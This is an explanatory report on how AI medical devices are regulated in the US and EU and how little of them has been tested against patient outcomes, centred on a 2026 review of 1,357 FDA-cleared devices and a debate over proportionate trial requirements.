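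*Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (Santos and Amorim-Lopes, 2025) reviewed cancer models that had both an external validation and some test of clinical usefulness. It screened 4,023 abstracts from 2014 to 2022 and included 56 studies. Many of the abstracts were about something else, and the review accepted only leading journals, so the 1.4% inclusion rate is not a pass rate for models. Even the 56 included studies reported calibration poorly. Their tests of usefulness involved 499 clinicians and 12 tools, and mostly found that clinicians did better with AI help. This is evidence about the clinicians' decisions rather than their patients' health.

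### What US regulators ask

Most AI devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 691 devices cleared up to 2023, of which 668 took this route. The route doesn't generally require a new clinical trial. According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% of orthopaedic devices reported no clinical testing and 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial. Most of the rest relied on stored cases.

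The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers provide much of the information the hospital wants. It recommends reporting results for different groups of patients, hiding the program's output from the people who set the reference standard, and keeping the test data from the developers. For software that helps doctors read images, it favours studies that compare doctors' performance with and without the program. It also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after sale, though the agency generally won't require one for a 510(k) device.

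These are still draft recommendations. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalising the guidance a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), finalized in August, lets a maker describe planned updates in advance. The maker can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A hospital should therefore ask which changes its supplier may make, and repeat at least part of its own test after each one.

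The FDA is still gathering opinions on generative AI, which produces text or images. It published a discussion paper on August 18, 2026, which, according to the law firm Katten, proposes asking for more evidence as a device becomes more independent and its task more serious. The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. On the page that presents the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

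### What EU regulators ask

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must review software in these classes before it is sold. The maker must supply a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after the software goes on sale. For most such software, the evaluation can use existing data without a new trial.

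The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring for AI devices that need this outside review. Users such as hospitals must also suspend use of a system and tell the supplier if they have reason to think it presents a risk, so they need a rule for switching the program off for legal as well as practical reasons. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

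US clearance and European approval concern a product's safety and performance for a stated use. They do not establish that the product will improve on what a particular hospital already does, so they cannot replace the hospital's own checks.

### Three devices out of 1,357

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 (2.5%) of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025 to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve of the 34 had posted results, and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Only three mainly measured a patient-centred outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Twenty-eight mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in for benefit, and three measured effects on workflow.

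Most of the trials were also small, with 500 participants or fewer in 25 of the 34. Companies sponsored 32 of them. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup, and only three did so by race or ethnicity.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials by collecting registration numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device, a method that could easily miss some. A summary won't include a trial that began after clearance, and a company may leave out the number of an earlier one. The team also searched PubMed for device names together with words such as "mortality", but this can miss papers that use a different product name. They acknowledge that they couldn't read every summary in full and didn't systematically look for unregistered studies.

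The review appears to omit the MASAI trial of breast screening. The trial is listed on ClinicalTrials.gov and tested Transpara, which the FDA first cleared in 2018, though to assist radiologists and not to decide how many of them read each scan. MASAI took place only in Sweden. The review lists no trial known to have taken place in a single country outside the US, and only one whose location is unknown. Whether MASAI should count as a fourth trial of patient-centred outcomes is debatable, because its main measure was interval cancers and not deaths.

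Other counts also suggest that 34 is too low. In the earlier set of 691 devices, 53 had at least some reported prospective data and six had a reported randomised trial. Prospective data needn't come from a registered trial, so the 53 and the 34 measure different things. The review of eye-imaging products found 131 studies of 36 products through searches for each product by name and contact with manufacturers. Seven of the products still had no peer-reviewed evidence, and only 38% of the studies were independent of the maker.

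The review's own table lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. The total of 1,357 devices may also include products for which a trial measuring survival would make little sense, such as software that sharpens a scan. The team did not sort the devices by risk.

The count of three is therefore best read as a minimum. But even if the review missed nine in ten trials with patient-centred outcomes, the true number would be only 30, or about 2% of the devices. The broad finding still holds despite the flaws in the count, but this doesn't mean the other devices are useless or unsafe.

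### The case against a trial for everything

Trials cost a lot and take years, while software changes within months. MASAI took about five years to report its main outcome. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. If the tool works, patients also go without it in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly judged rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment.

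If a trial shows that a program helps, the result can also apply to later versions. The maker can check this by running the old and new versions on the same stored scans. If the new version finds the same cancers with no more false alarms, and staff use it in the same way, the trial's result probably still applies. A new trial becomes necessary when staff use the program for a different task.

The objection about cost is stronger, particularly for tools with small effects. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages: a retrospective test on varied patients before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres afterwards. A trial of 2,000 people could reliably detect a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, but detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 27,000. A fixed minimum could therefore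 impose a large expense on many companies without showing whether their tools help patients.

It makes more sense to match the evidence to the harm an error could do. The Chamber supports the FDA's idea of considering both how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The bleeding program would need different evidence for different jobs. If it only reorders a queue, silent running and a pilot may be enough. If it gives radiologists a second opinion, the maker should show that they read scans better with it than without it. If it sends patients home without a radiologist, it needs a large trial first.

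Few hospitals that build their own models could afford the full regulatory process for a commercial device. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

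Any scheme that requires less evidence for lower-risk tools depends on people using each tool as its maker described. If a radiologist is too busy to check a program that is officially advisory, its output can become the decision. A hospital that buys a program based on lighter evidence should therefore measure how often staff overrule the program's mistakes, and ask for stronger evidence if they rarely do.
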